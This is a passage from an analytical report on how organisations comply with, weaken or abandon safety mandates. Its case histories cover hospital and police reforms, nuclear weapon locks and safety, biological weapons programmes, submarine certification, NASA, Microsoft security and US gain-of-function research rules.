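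The units joined the programme in groups at different times, so Bion and colleagues could track infections in those still waiting. Infections were already falling there, and the decline did not speed up once units had received the training. Bion and colleagues concluded that the fall was probably part of a wider trend, though a simple before-and-after comparison would have made the programme look like a great success. Some waiting units may have heard about the programme and started early, which would hide part of its effect. Michigan's project had no waiting group for comparison, so a similar trend there could have been mistaken for an effect of the project.

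Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited English units to find out what the programme had changed. In *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), they classed 11 of the 17 participating units they studied as "low impact". Those units responded to the programme mainly, and sometimes only, by setting up a system for collecting infection data. Many staff saw the programme as another infection campaign handed down by the government.

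Most of the recommended practice was already in place. Staff knew the precautions and used them widely in all the units observed, including two that had not joined the programme. What looks like symbolic compliance in the low-impact units may therefore have involved very little resistance. An order to do what people already do will show no effect, however well they obey it. This could also partly explain the Ontario result, if surgeons there were already taking most of the steps on the checklist.

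### Police forces after the monitor leaves

Courts often oversee compliance with American police reform agreements, which was not true of any of the hospital programmes. A law passed in 1994 allows the federal Department of Justice to sue a police force that shows a pattern or practice of violating people's rights, and many cities settle. In the strongest settlements, known as consent decrees, a judge can enforce the terms, and an independent monitor inspects the force's records and reports on its progress. The terms commonly cover how officers report their use of force, how the police investigate complaints and how supervisors identify officers with repeated problems.

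In *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (2015), Joshua Chanin looked at what happened after federal oversight of police forces ended. The results were mixed, and completing an agreement did not guarantee that its reforms would last. The mixed results are more significant because a judge normally releases a force only after it has shown that it complies, so a study of released forces starts with those that did best under supervision.

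The success of forces still under supervision is easy to overstate, because the Justice Department tends to step in after scandals, when a force is near its worst and would likely improve somewhat even without an agreement. Comparing these forces with similar ones that the department never sued would help, but those may have had fewer problems to begin with.

Police figures on the use of force can also mislead in both directions. A new rule may make officers report incidents they used to ignore, so recorded force can rise while actual force falls. Once the monitor has gone, the police are again the main source of information about their own conduct, and a drop in recorded incidents may mean only that officers have stopped filling in the forms. Sign-in books in Rajasthan's police stations were unreliable, which is a reason to keep some unannounced outside checks after an agreement ends.

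The timing of any decline would show what had sustained the reforms. If officers' behaviour worsened soon after the monitor left, inspection had probably mattered most. If it worsened only after a reforming police chief retired, the chief was probably more important. A follow-up that ends a year after the monitor leaves could miss that later decline.

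## Case histories of weapons safety and disarmament orders

Historians can follow a mandate for decades after its sponsor has left, which few of the hospital and police studies could do. They can also use letters, minutes and testimony to find out why people objected. In the four cases below, the implementing organisations were armed forces or agencies close to them. Much of their work was secret, and most had a serious reason to object, because a precaution against disaster might also stop a weapon or an operation from working when needed.

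| Mandate | Sponsors | Main objection | Outside checks | Later state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locks and safer designs for US nuclear weapons, from 1962 | President Kennedy, later Congress | A weapon might fail in war | Officials with security clearance, then Congress and the press | Largely achieved, after 15 to 30 years |
| End of US biological weapons, 1969 | President Nixon | Loss of a way to retaliate | Public destruction, then a Senate inquiry | Programme gone, though the CIA kept a small stock until 1975 |
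| End of Soviet biological weapons, 1990 and 1992 | Presidents Gorbachev and Yeltsin | Loss of a weapon the West was thought to have | A few foreign visits | Disputed |
| Pentagon plan to reduce civilian harm, 2022 | Defense Secretary Austin, then Congress | Limits on combat operations | Congress, auditors and the press | New leaders began to cut it in 2025 |

### Locks on nuclear weapons

In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those held by American units. The locks, later called permissive action links, kept a weapon from working until someone entered a code. Kennedy and his national security adviser had already withheld weapons from allies until plans for the locks were under way, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. Officials worried that an ally might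 seize a weapon or that a psychotic person might fire one.

The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) records Kennedy's order and the advice behind it. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options, and he chose the broadest, which would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964. The following March, the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the work the highest national priority.

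The armed services opposed the locks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officers, argued that no single device could be expected to increase both safety and readiness. Their objection had merit. If the Air Force fitted locks to 1,000 missiles and each lock jammed once in 200 attempts, about five missiles would fail in a war because of their locks, and officers could demonstrate the problem in any exercise. But if the same locks prevented one unauthorised launch in thirty years, nobody might ever know.

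Wiesner thought the equipment would not make the weapons less reliable, but he acknowledged that they would not work if the code failed to arrive. He therefore pointed out that headquarters could, if necessary, release the code to the American officer guarding the weapon. The unit would then be as ready to fire as before and no better controlled, although an inspector who only counted locks would still find full compliance.

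Kennedy's order did not mention Minuteman, the long-range missile that the Air Force kept in silos in the United States. In August 1963, officials put off a decision on locks for it until they had a feasibility report, according to a catalogue entry for the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963). In 2004, Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, asked Robert McNamara, who had been defense secretary in 1963, about the locks. Blair writes that McNamara said he had personally seen to it that they were installed, in an essay that a blogger reposted under the title *CDI.ORG is now owned by a domain squatter* (2013).

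Blair himself, by contrast, claimed that from 1962 to 1977 the Air Force used a code of eight zeros, which every crew knew, because it worried more about delaying an ordered launch than about an unauthorised one. When the House Armed Services Committee asked about this, the military replied that such a code "has never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile (Nextgov, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*, 2014).

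Blair (2015) answered with the Air Force's own documents. In a 1973 manual, the normal setting of the relevant panel was eight zeros, and the crews' launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. He also quoted the 1977 history of Strategic Air Command, the part of the Air Force that ran the missiles. In that history, dated August 1978, the command's historians explained that the command had needed to remove the code from the launch centres to end their "independent launch capability". According to Blair, the reply to Congress described the later procedure, in which crews wait for a code from outside, as if it had been in place throughout the 1970s.

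Blair chose these documents to support his own case, and he had founded Global Zero, which campaigns to eliminate nuclear weapons. But the manual is hard to reconcile with the denial. The command's history matters more than the digits, because if the code was already in the launch centre, a random number would have restrained the crew no better than a row of zeros.

It is less clear whether the Air Force disobeyed anyone. Steven Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, objected that Blair had confused locks on weapons with other systems for controlling their use. Kennedy's order covered weapons in NATO commands, so Blair accused the Air Force only of violating the order's spirit. If McNamara gave a separate order for Minuteman, the all-zero code would be an extreme case of symbolic compliance, but the evidence for that order is his memory four decades later.

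The 1977 change came about largely because the Air Force wanted to save money. According to Blair, the command wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, so it decided to let one of the two officers sleep during a shift. That weakened a rule requiring two people to watch each other, and an outside code made up for it. Blair says the crews had been sleeping on duty all along. The Air Force accepted the control once the code solved a staffing problem. The codes now come from the National Security Agency and U.S. Strategic Command, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button*.

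### Safer bombs and the engineers who wanted them

Locks guard nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, but the weapons can also go off by accident. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two nuclear bombs. Engineers at Sandia, the government laboratory responsible for much of the weapons' safety equipment, concluded that a single switch had prevented a catastrophe. In 1968 the Pentagon required future designs to have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of a premature nuclear explosion in an accident. By 1972 Sandia had a design intended to meet that standard.

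In 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, signed a letter arguing that seven types of older aircraft-delivered weapon should be repaired or retired. Officials responded with what William Stevens, a former Sandia safety official, called "mostly delaying actions". Sandia's engineers then toured offices with a board of burned and crushed weapon parts to show what a fire could do. Some defence officials were furious and took the display as an attack on their management of the arsenal (National Security Archive, 2022, drawing on a history by Stevens).

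Some of the resistance came from inside Sandia. Senior managers feared that calling for repairs would imply the laboratory had been wrong about safety for years, and they expected new weapons to replace the old ones eventually. The engineers had more success with new designs because they could refuse to approve a weapon that lacked the safety system, a power they did not have over weapons already in military hands.

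Officials could delay the repairs without breaking any rule. A 1984 Pentagon directive called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements", so the people who set those requirements could decide how much safety it required. Budgets also allowed delay, because the programme for improving old weapons gave priority to building new ones. A presidential task group complained in 1985 that engineers had identified safety improvements in 1973 but work on them had not begun until 1984.

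Congress eventually asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell, to review the whole system. Their report, the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), explains why the internal checks had been weak. The armed service that used a weapon always chaired the two joint groups that reviewed it, and most of the members usually reported to that service. A one-star admiral chaired a newer safety committee that included some two-star officers, so pressing a complaint could harm his career. The Energy Department's top nuclear weapons post had been vacant, or filled only temporarily, for more than three years.

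The engineers worried most about a short-range missile carried by bombers on alert. Engineers and officials had warned since 1974 that a fire on the runway might scatter its plutonium or even cause a nuclear explosion. Senior officials avoided the issue until 1989, when Senator John Glenn took an interest. Sandia's directors then testified to Congress, and the *Washington Post* published the story.

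In May 1990, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney was still defending the safety of a different warhead (Los Angeles Times, 1990). In June he took the short-range missile off the alert bombers, and by the end of the year he had permanently banned loading it on them in peacetime. In *Nuclear Warhead Safety*, Drell, Foster and Townes (1990) found that 52 per cent of the arsenal had the modern safety system 18 years after Sandia developed it.

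In 1983 planners had to choose an explosive for the warhead of the Trident II submarine missile. A safer explosive was available, but it was bulkier. According to the panel, using it would have meant about 10 per cent less range, seven warheads instead of eight, or somewhat less powerful warheads. The planners chose performance, partly because they thought that submarines kept the missiles far enough from the public to make the safety benefit very small. By 1990 arms-control talks were likely to reduce the number of warheads on each missile. Drell and colleagues pointed out that, with this lighter load, even a missile with the safer explosive would fly further than the existing one. The military objection had been sound in 1983 but was now much weaker, and the panel called for an immediate review.

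The services could also point to their record. No American weapon had ever exploded by accident with a nuclear yield, and the panel praised the military's care in handling them. The military did not always get its way, either. When a safety review found that a crew member might be able to launch a Polaris submarine missile without authorization, the Navy proposed a remedy that Richard Shay, a civilian official at the Atomic Energy Commission, thought inadequate. The Pentagon's top nuclear official agreed with Shay, who got a raise, and the Navy had to spend millions of dollars on further changes.

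*Nuclear Weapons Safety*, an assessment by the Los Alamos Study Group, a campaign group, reports that the panel's concerns were mostly resolved by 1995 and attributes much of this to the retirement of old weapons. The end of the Cold War had made many of them unnecessary. The engineers' long campaign probably made some changes happen sooner, but it is hard to say how much sooner.

### Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons

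In 1969 Nixon ordered an end to the offensive biological weapons programme that the Army ran from Fort Detrick in Maryland. His order met much less resistance, partly because the military had less to lose. Many officials doubted that commanders would ever use weapons whose effects were slow and hard to predict, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

Defense Secretary Melvin Laird asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons policy, and Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one in May 1969. The State Department, the Pentagon, the CIA and the White House's science advisers all contributed, so the Army could not control its conclusions. Kissinger's staff asked for options with arguments on each side. Requiring a single recommendation that every agency could accept would have given the Joint Chiefs something close to a veto.

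The Joint Chiefs argued to Nixon at a National Security Council meeting in November that the military should keep an offensive biological capability. He overruled them a week later, deciding that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and limit research to defence. But he let the military keep capabilities it valued more, which made up most of what the review covered. It retained its chemical weapons, subject to a promise not to use lethal or incapacitating ones first, and could continue to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam.

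A narrow reading of Nixon's ban on biological weapons soon appeared. Toxins are poisons that living things produce, but they are not alive, so defence officials could argue that they were chemicals and still permitted. Nixon ruled this out in February 1970 by renouncing toxins as well. His decision played the same role as the clarifying letter in the earlier example of the minister's testing order, and it worked for the Army's programme.

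The Army destroyed its main stocks of biological weapons in 1971 and 1972. Nixon turned much of Fort Detrick over to cancer research and the production site at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, over to research on toxic substances. These steps made the outcome hard to undo, and other agencies were now paying for new work by many of the same people in the same buildings. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 later made the president's choice a treaty obligation.

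In 1975 a Senate committee under Frank Church, which was investigating abuses by the intelligence agencies, heard that the CIA still had about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a few milligrams of cobra venom, which agency staff had recently found in a laboratory storeroom in Washington. Richard Helms, the CIA's director in 1970, testified that he had ordered such material destroyed, but he had given the order orally. Nathan Gordon, the chemist in charge, said he had kept the toxin because it was so difficult to produce and because he did not think the president's directive applied to the CIA.

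Gordon's reasons show that one person's resistance and confusion can be mixed. He may honestly have misread the directive, but the misreading suited a scientist who did not want to throw away rare material. Because the stock was secret, no outsider could have corrected him. The quantity was trivial compared with the arsenal the Army had destroyed, but the case shows that a mandate can fail in one storeroom even when it succeeds in a department of three million people.

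### Gorbachev, Yeltsin and the Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the same treaty and secretly expanded its programme. From the early 1970s, much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that claimed to make vaccines and other civilian products. The defence ministry also ran its own laboratories. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 60 people, officials blamed contaminated meat.

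The pressure to end the Soviet biological weapons programme came from abroad. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. Margaret Thatcher and George H. W. Bush then raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev. Historians disagree about how much Gorbachev had known and how hard he tried to end it, so he may have been a weaker sponsor than Kennedy or Nixon.

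Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, writes in his memoir, *Biohazard* (1999), that he drafted a decree ending the offensive work and that Gorbachev issued it in May 1990. In the final text, Alibek found a new paragraph requiring Biopreparat to keep its facilities ready for future production, and he blamed his superior, Yury Kalinin. If he is right, the implementing organisation weakened the order before it took effect, and managers could choose which part to obey. Alibek wrote after moving to the United States, and his memoir presents him as the person who wanted to stop, so his account of a private bureaucratic dispute deserves some caution.

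Many in the Soviet programme believed that the Americans had secretly continued their own. They thought Nixon's renunciation was a trick and that obeying Gorbachev would mean disarming alone. They were wrong, but officers had little means of checking, and American secrecy in earlier decades had made the belief easier to hold.

British and American experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Their hosts used up time with long meals and speeches, kept some rooms closed and gave implausible explanations for equipment. The visitors could still see that some plants were far larger than any civilian product seemed to require, and that some test chambers made little sense for vaccine research. They could not establish what the staff had been making a month earlier, because workers can clean a production line before a visit and equipment used to make weapons can also make vaccines. They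 also could not rule out work at sites they never saw.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Boris Yeltsin went much further than Gorbachev. In 1992 he acknowledged the biological weapons programme, admitted that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths and banned the work by decree. However, he put Anatoly Kuntsevich, a general from the Soviet chemical weapons programme, in charge of compliance. Yeltsin had few other experts to choose from, because most people who understood the biological programme had worked in it or in something similar. Those who impose mandates on technical organisations often face this problem.

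In September 1992 Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to biological sites. Foreign experts visited several non-military sites in 1993 and 1994. Russia insisted on visiting sites in the West in return, and the arrangement broke down before any foreigner had inspected the defence ministry's main biological laboratories. Meanwhile, Biopreparat lost most of its state funding and many of its scientists. These losses shrank the programme regardless of what its managers wanted, so it is difficult to know how much of the decline was due to obedience.

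The result was clearer in Kazakhstan. One of the largest Soviet anthrax plants was at Stepnogorsk, which became part of independent Kazakhstan in 1991. The new government had no use for the plant and invited in the Americans, who paid to dismantle it. The Russian military had lost control of the site, so its objections no longer mattered.

Since 2021 the US State Department has said in its annual compliance reports that Russia has an offensive biological weapons programme, which Russia denies. The reports give little public evidence. Yeltsin's ban may have failed at the military sites, or a later government may have restarted the programme. Outsiders cannot tell which happened without access to the laboratories and their records.

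### The Pentagon's civilian harm plan

In the last case, the reversal came mainly from above. In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military mistook an aid worker for a terrorist. Newspaper investigations then described repeated errors in earlier strikes and superficial inquiries into them. In January 2022 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered a plan to reduce civilian harm, and the Pentagon published it that August.

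The plan called for specialist staff in the military commands, better information about where civilians were, a common system for recording harm, and a centre to collect lessons and advise commanders. Congress wrote this centre, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, into law at the end of 2022. A year later the Pentagon issued Instruction 3000.17, which turned much of the plan into standing policy. The mandate thus had support in law and policy, as well as a sponsor and new staff with an interest in keeping it.

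The objection was again about readiness. Some officers worried that procedures developed for counter-terrorism strikes would be too slow for a war against another major power, in which commanders might choose thousands of targets a day. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2024 that officials were unsure how the plan applied to such wars. Supporters answered that better information about civilians also helps prevent wasted strikes and attacks on friendly troops. Both can be true, since a check that is easy to carry out with days to plan may be impractical with only minutes.

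Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in January 2025. He had long argued that lawyers and restrictive rules stopped American soldiers from fighting effectively, and he soon replaced the services' top lawyers. In March, American newspapers reported that the Pentagon planned to close both the civilian harm office and the centre. Hegseth openly disagreed with the purpose of Austin's plan, so staff did not need to wait quietly for Austin to leave in order to escape it.

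The statute made it harder to abolish the centre outright, because a defense secretary can rewrite a Pentagon instruction but only Congress can repeal the requirement for a centre. However, the law does not guarantee that the centre will be large or that commanders will listen to it, and a secretary can move its experts to other jobs while keeping it open in name. Counting the laws and instructions in force is therefore a poor way to judge what remains after 2025. Better evidence would be the number of specialists still working in the commands, whether planners consult them before strikes, and whether anyone investigates reports of civilian deaths.

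Even those measures would not show directly whether the plan saves lives. The number of civilians killed depends heavily on how many strikes the United States carries out and where, so deaths could fall in a year with few strikes even if the plan had been abandoned. The military's counts have also often been far lower than those of outside groups.

### What secrecy does to compliance and to the evidence

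The cases are most useful for showing why people acted and in what order. A statistical study could show that American nuclear weapons became safer between 1974 and 1990, but not that engineers had been asking for the changes throughout, or that officials acted after a senator and a newspaper got involved. This order of events makes it unlikely that a lack of technical knowledge caused the delay.

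Secrecy helped the people who wanted to delay. In the compliance inequality, it lowers *q*, the chance that someone checks, and reduces the number of people who could impose a penalty. Officials may have good reasons for secrecy, because a published list of weapon defects could help an enemy. The House Armed Services Committee panel therefore proposed checkers with full security clearance who would challenge each design and could bypass the chain of command to take a dispute to the secretaries of defense and energy. Shay's dispute with the Navy suggests that this can work when a senior official is willing to listen.

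Historians see a very uneven selection of these episodes. Scandals and accidents lead to inquiries, while nobody asks to see the file on an order that everyone obeyed. Suppose governments issue 100 secret safety orders and 20 fail. If historians learn about half of the failures but only one in eight of the successes, they will know of ten of each and put the failure rate at 50 per cent instead of 20. But secrecy can also hide failures. If nobody had discovered the toxin in the CIA's storeroom, Nixon's order would look like a complete success.

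The people who write these accounts are rarely neutral either. Stevens had spent years arguing with the officials he criticised, and the National Security Archive notes that a complete history would need more from the other side. He wanted specialists across the government to read his work, but the Energy Department classified it at a higher level than he intended. A censored version reached the public only in 2022, 21 years after he finished it.

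## Case histories from submarines, spaceflight, software and virus research

Military officers objected to nuclear weapon locks because a jammed lock could stop a weapon from firing. The US Navy's rules for building submarines created less conflict because preventing sinkings also kept submarines available for war. Those rules have been in force for more than sixty years, much longer than comparable rules at NASA, at Microsoft or in American virus research.

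### A submarine programme that has lasted since 1963

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive off New England. All 129 people aboard died, 17 of them civilians (Eccles, 2013, *Submarine Safety in the U.S. Navy*). The Navy never established the exact cause. Its investigators thought a pipe joint had burst and flooded the engine room, that spray had caused short circuits that shut down the reactor, and that ice had then blocked the compressed air meant to empty the ballast tanks.

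The Navy had been warned about Thresher's brazed joints. Sullivan (2003) told the House Science Committee in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan* that the submarine had about 3,000 of these joints exposed to sea pressure. During its last overhaul, workers tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, but only where testing would not delay the ship. They found 14 per cent substandard, which implies more than 400 substandard joints across the submarine.

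The Navy started the Submarine Safety Program, or SUBSAFE, that December. Eccles describes its narrow aim as "maximum reasonable assurance" that the hull will keep water out and that the crew can recover if it does not. On every submarine, the Navy draws a certification boundary around the structures and systems that serve those two purposes. For the parts inside it, the shipyard must keep records of measurements or tests that someone else can verify. A signature stating that a weld is sound is not enough without the test results.

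Certification continues after the submarine enters service. Anyone who opens a certified system must record what they disturbed and show that they restored it properly. Since 1969 the Navy has also required regular inspections of critical parts for a submarine to keep operating without restrictions.

The manager responsible for a submarine's cost and schedule cannot waive these requirements. In 2003 that authority belonged to Sullivan's office, and a separate safety office checked compliance. A manager who wanted to use a substandard part could choose only among options that the technical authority had accepted. Auditors examine each submarine before its sea trials. Duryea writes in *U.S. Navy's Submarine Safety Culture* that they also visit shipyards and other facilities to compare written procedures with actual practice.

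Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat, about one every three years. Rear Admiral J. Clarke Orzalli, who chaired the SUBSAFE oversight committee from 2010 to 2012, writes that the Navy lost no SUBSAFE-certified submarine in the programme's first 50 years. At the old rate it would have lost about 17.

SUBSAFE is probably not the only reason submarine losses fell. The rate had already dropped to about one loss every six years after the Second World War. Of the three submarines lost in that period, Cochino sank after a battery explosion and Stickleback after a collision, and the programme addresses neither hazard. Other improvements in equipment and seamanship must have helped too.

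The uncertified submarine Scorpion sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard. The Navy had postponed part of the submarine's safety work to keep more submarines at sea. Investigators still disagree about the cause, and Sullivan testified that SUBSAFE would probably not have prevented the loss. But the postponement shows that operational demands could weaken even this programme while memories of Thresher were fresh.

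Standards slipped again in the 1980s. Sullivan told the committee that reviews at the time had found complacency after years of success, and that people had begun to treat requirements as goals. Audits by the separate safety office, which the Navy had created in 1985, helped to reveal the problem. The arrangement that NASA's investigators later admired was therefore partly a correction made more than twenty years after the disaster.

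The audits did not stop a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, from falsifying strength and toughness results for at least 240 batches of steel castings from 1985 to 2017. Many of the castings were for submarine hulls. She later suggested that she had passed some batches because she thought testing the steel at minus 100 degrees Fahrenheit was stupid. The Navy knows of no hull that failed as a result. Her case is an example of symbolic compliance by an expert who disagreed with a rule, in one of the most closely audited safety programmes in the American government.

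### NASA's attempt to copy the Navy

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven astronauts. A piece of foam had struck its wing during launch, and managers had decided that the damage was not a danger. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) reports that investigators expected to find safety staff closely involved in every important review, but did not.

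The board recommended an independent engineering authority that would control all technical requirements and waivers. Graham Warwick, writing for Flightglobal, reported that the board had no confidence in safety that rested only on "renewed post-accident vigilance". Stephen Turcotte, a board member, told him that the shuttle programme should not decide its own safety margins. Testimony from October 2003, published by the Department of Energy, explains that having to ask someone outside the programme for a waiver makes managers produce the analysis to justify it, and that a closer analysis of the foam might have revealed the danger.

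NASA was slow to agree on a structure. At a House hearing on the Navy's methods, one committee member said NASA's first ideas were far from adequate (SpaceRef's *Space Station Incident Highlights Need For NASA Reorganization*). In late 2004 the agency gave its chief engineer a role in approving launches, independent of the shuttle programme's managers and funding (Government Executive's *Risky Business*, 2005). He delegated his authority to selected specialists across the agency. Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005) lists an independently funded engineering "conscience" among the changes NASA said it had made.

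That version lasted about a year. Michael Griffin became NASA's administrator in April 2005, and after the first shuttle flight that summer he and the chief engineer moved technical authority into the existing engineering departments. Critics thought the first arrangement had blurred responsibility, because an engineering director could be in charge of the work while a specialist in a parallel network had the final say. Engineers now reported through the directors of NASA's field centres, and programme managers reported through headquarters. A dispute could go up both lines to the administrator. The change formally reversed the earlier arrangement, but NASA still had engineers with authority to challenge a programme.

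The new system had its first serious test in June 2006. The chief engineer and the head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come loose. They did not appeal, since the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The system gave them no veto, and Griffin overruled them. The flight was successful. Unlike engineers' concerns about Columbia, their objections had reached the top of the agency and become public.

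The independence of NASA's engineering and safety oversight had weakened by 2017. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that two people overseeing engineering and safety for the agency's new Moon rocket and capsule also held jobs in the programme, which exposed them to cost and schedule pressure. The GAO compared this to the conditions that the Columbia board had criticised.

The shuttle's later flights are weak evidence of how well the reform worked. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the 22 after Columbia. If nothing had improved, there would still have been about a 68 per cent chance that all 22 would return safely.

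### Microsoft after the Gates memo

In January 2002 Bill Gates wrote to all Microsoft employees that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, they should choose security. Computer worms had spread through the company's products the previous year, and customers were complaining. Windows developers stopped most new work for about two months to take training and look for flaws in their code.

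Microsoft turned this effort into the Security Development Lifecycle, a process that became mandatory for most products in 2004. Developers had to work out how someone might attack a product, run tools that search for common errors and pass a final review by security staff before release. Microsoft counted 24 serious security bulletins in the first year of Windows Server 2003, against 62 for Windows 2000 over the same length of time. Both figures came from the company, and the newer system also had other improvements, but the difference is large.

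Gates gave up full-time work at Microsoft in 2008, and the development process continued. In 2014, under a new chief executive, Satya Nadella, the company closed Trustworthy Computing, the group that had led the work, and moved its staff into other divisions. The process survived this too, but the security staff no longer had a separate group whose main purpose was to argue for security against product teams.

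The damage done by the reorganisation is hard to judge because Microsoft's business was changing at the same time. The 2004 process suited software that customers installed on their own machines. As customers moved to Microsoft's cloud services, security also came to depend on how the company ran those services. Developers could follow the old process faithfully and still miss the risks in running them, which is a form of drift.

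In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations, including the State and Commerce departments. The key dated from 2016. Microsoft had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after the procedure caused an outage, and had not automated the process. The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did.

In April 2024 the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major breaches for the US government, called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It cited Gates's memo and concluded that the company had drifted away from it. The board advised Nadella to consider delaying new features until security improved. That June a former employee told ProPublica that managers had put off fixing a different weakness for years, partly to avoid endangering a government contract.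 Russian hackers later exploited the weakness. Microsoft did not dispute his main findings but said that protecting customers was its highest priority.

Microsoft had already launched its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, and expanded it in May 2024. Nadella told staff in a memo to put security first when it conflicted with another priority, and the company tied part of senior executives' pay to security goals. Seventeen days after the memo, Microsoft announced Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saved pictures of the user's screen. Researchers quickly showed that an intruder could read the stored records, and Microsoft delayed and redesigned the feature. The episode suggests that product teams had not yet changed how they worked, but that managers would now postpone a prominent AI product over security.

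Microsoft's Secure Future Initiative (SFI) has had far more resources than most mandates. By April 2025 it had used the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers for 11 months and had 28 objectives (THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025)). Microsoft called it the largest cybersecurity engineering project in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* scorns that claim because the company had not stopped developing its main products as it had in 2002.

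Microsoft's latest progress report, *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are nearly complete and twelve with significant progress. If the total is still 28, ten objectives are in none of these groups. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant login protects 99.97 per cent of the combinations of users and devices, and that the company has removed 1.4 million unused applications. However, default settings block unapproved sources in only 83 per cent of software-building pipelines.

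These figures cover practices that should make attacks harder, and they are more informative than the security training completion rate of more than 99 per cent. But Microsoft chose the measures and collected the data. In July 2025 attackers got around the company's first fix for a flaw in its SharePoint software and broke into organisations around the world, so activity inside the company is not a reliable guide to customers' safety.

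In January 2025 the Trump administration also removed the outside check on Microsoft by dismissing the members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board could never compel Microsoft to act, but it could question the company and publish its findings. Microsoft's programme, like AI laboratories' own safety pledges, now depends mainly on leaders who can change their minds and on customers who can seldom see inside it.

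### The changing rules on virus research

In 2011 two research teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Critics feared the virus might escape or someone might copy it. Supporters thought the work could show which natural mutations to watch for. People call these experiments "gain-of-function" research, though the term also covers much harmless biology.

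In 2014 government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu, and staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but over the next three years the National Institutes of Health (NIH) let ten continue. The exemptions may have been sensible, since some of the work concerned vaccines or the animal models used to test treatments.

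A review framework replaced the pause in December 2017. Under it, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the parent of NIH, was to review proposals for research that might create an enhanced virus capable of causing a pandemic. Its reviewers could recommend changes or advise against the work, but the funding agency made the final decision. The Congressional Research Service (2022), which advises Congress, reported that HHS appeared to be the only agency that had set up such a process.

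The reviewers considered only four projects. HHS says the first two had received funding before the pause, and the researchers then had to spend the money on other work. In 2018 the reviewers found both acceptable with changes. They rejected the riskiest parts of a third project referred in 2019 and a fourth referred in 2024. NIH paid for the safer parts of the third and none of the fourth. The process therefore affected the few projects that reached it.

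Critics saw the small number as a sign that funding agencies read the rules too narrowly. Agencies had to refer work that was "reasonably anticipated" to produce an enhanced virus. In *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), government auditors at GAO criticised the lack of a standard for interpreting that phrase and asked HHS to write one. HHS had not done so by December 2025, according to GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), though federal departments had carried out 49 of GAO's 58 recommendations on pathogen research over the previous decade.

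The best-known dispute over the rules concerns NIH-funded experiments on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China. NIH decided that the work did not need the special review because nobody had shown that those viruses infected people. Critics thought NIH was evading the rules, but NIH thought it had read them correctly. The count of four cannot settle the argument, because the pause and the prospect of a long review may also have led scientists to propose fewer experiments of this kind.

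In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that covered more types of experiment than the earlier rules, but fewer than many scientists had feared from a proposal the year before (University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024)). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long criticised federal oversight as too weak, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that he would give it an A minus. He found it clearer than the old guidance but wanted the government to publish more about risky projects.

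The 2024 policy never took effect. Universities had prepared to comply from 6 May 2025, but on 5 May President Trump signed an order to revise or replace it within 120 days (Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) accuses researchers of using subjective interpretations to evade earlier rules. NIH withdrew its instructions for the policy, stopped accepting proposals for dangerous gain-of-function work and suspended funding for existing projects.

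The ban on funding took effect long before the rules meant to define it. The new policy missed its deadline in early September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist and critic of the research who had briefly advised NIH on the drafts, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The White House science office was responsible for the policy, so resistance by virologists does not obviously explain the delay.

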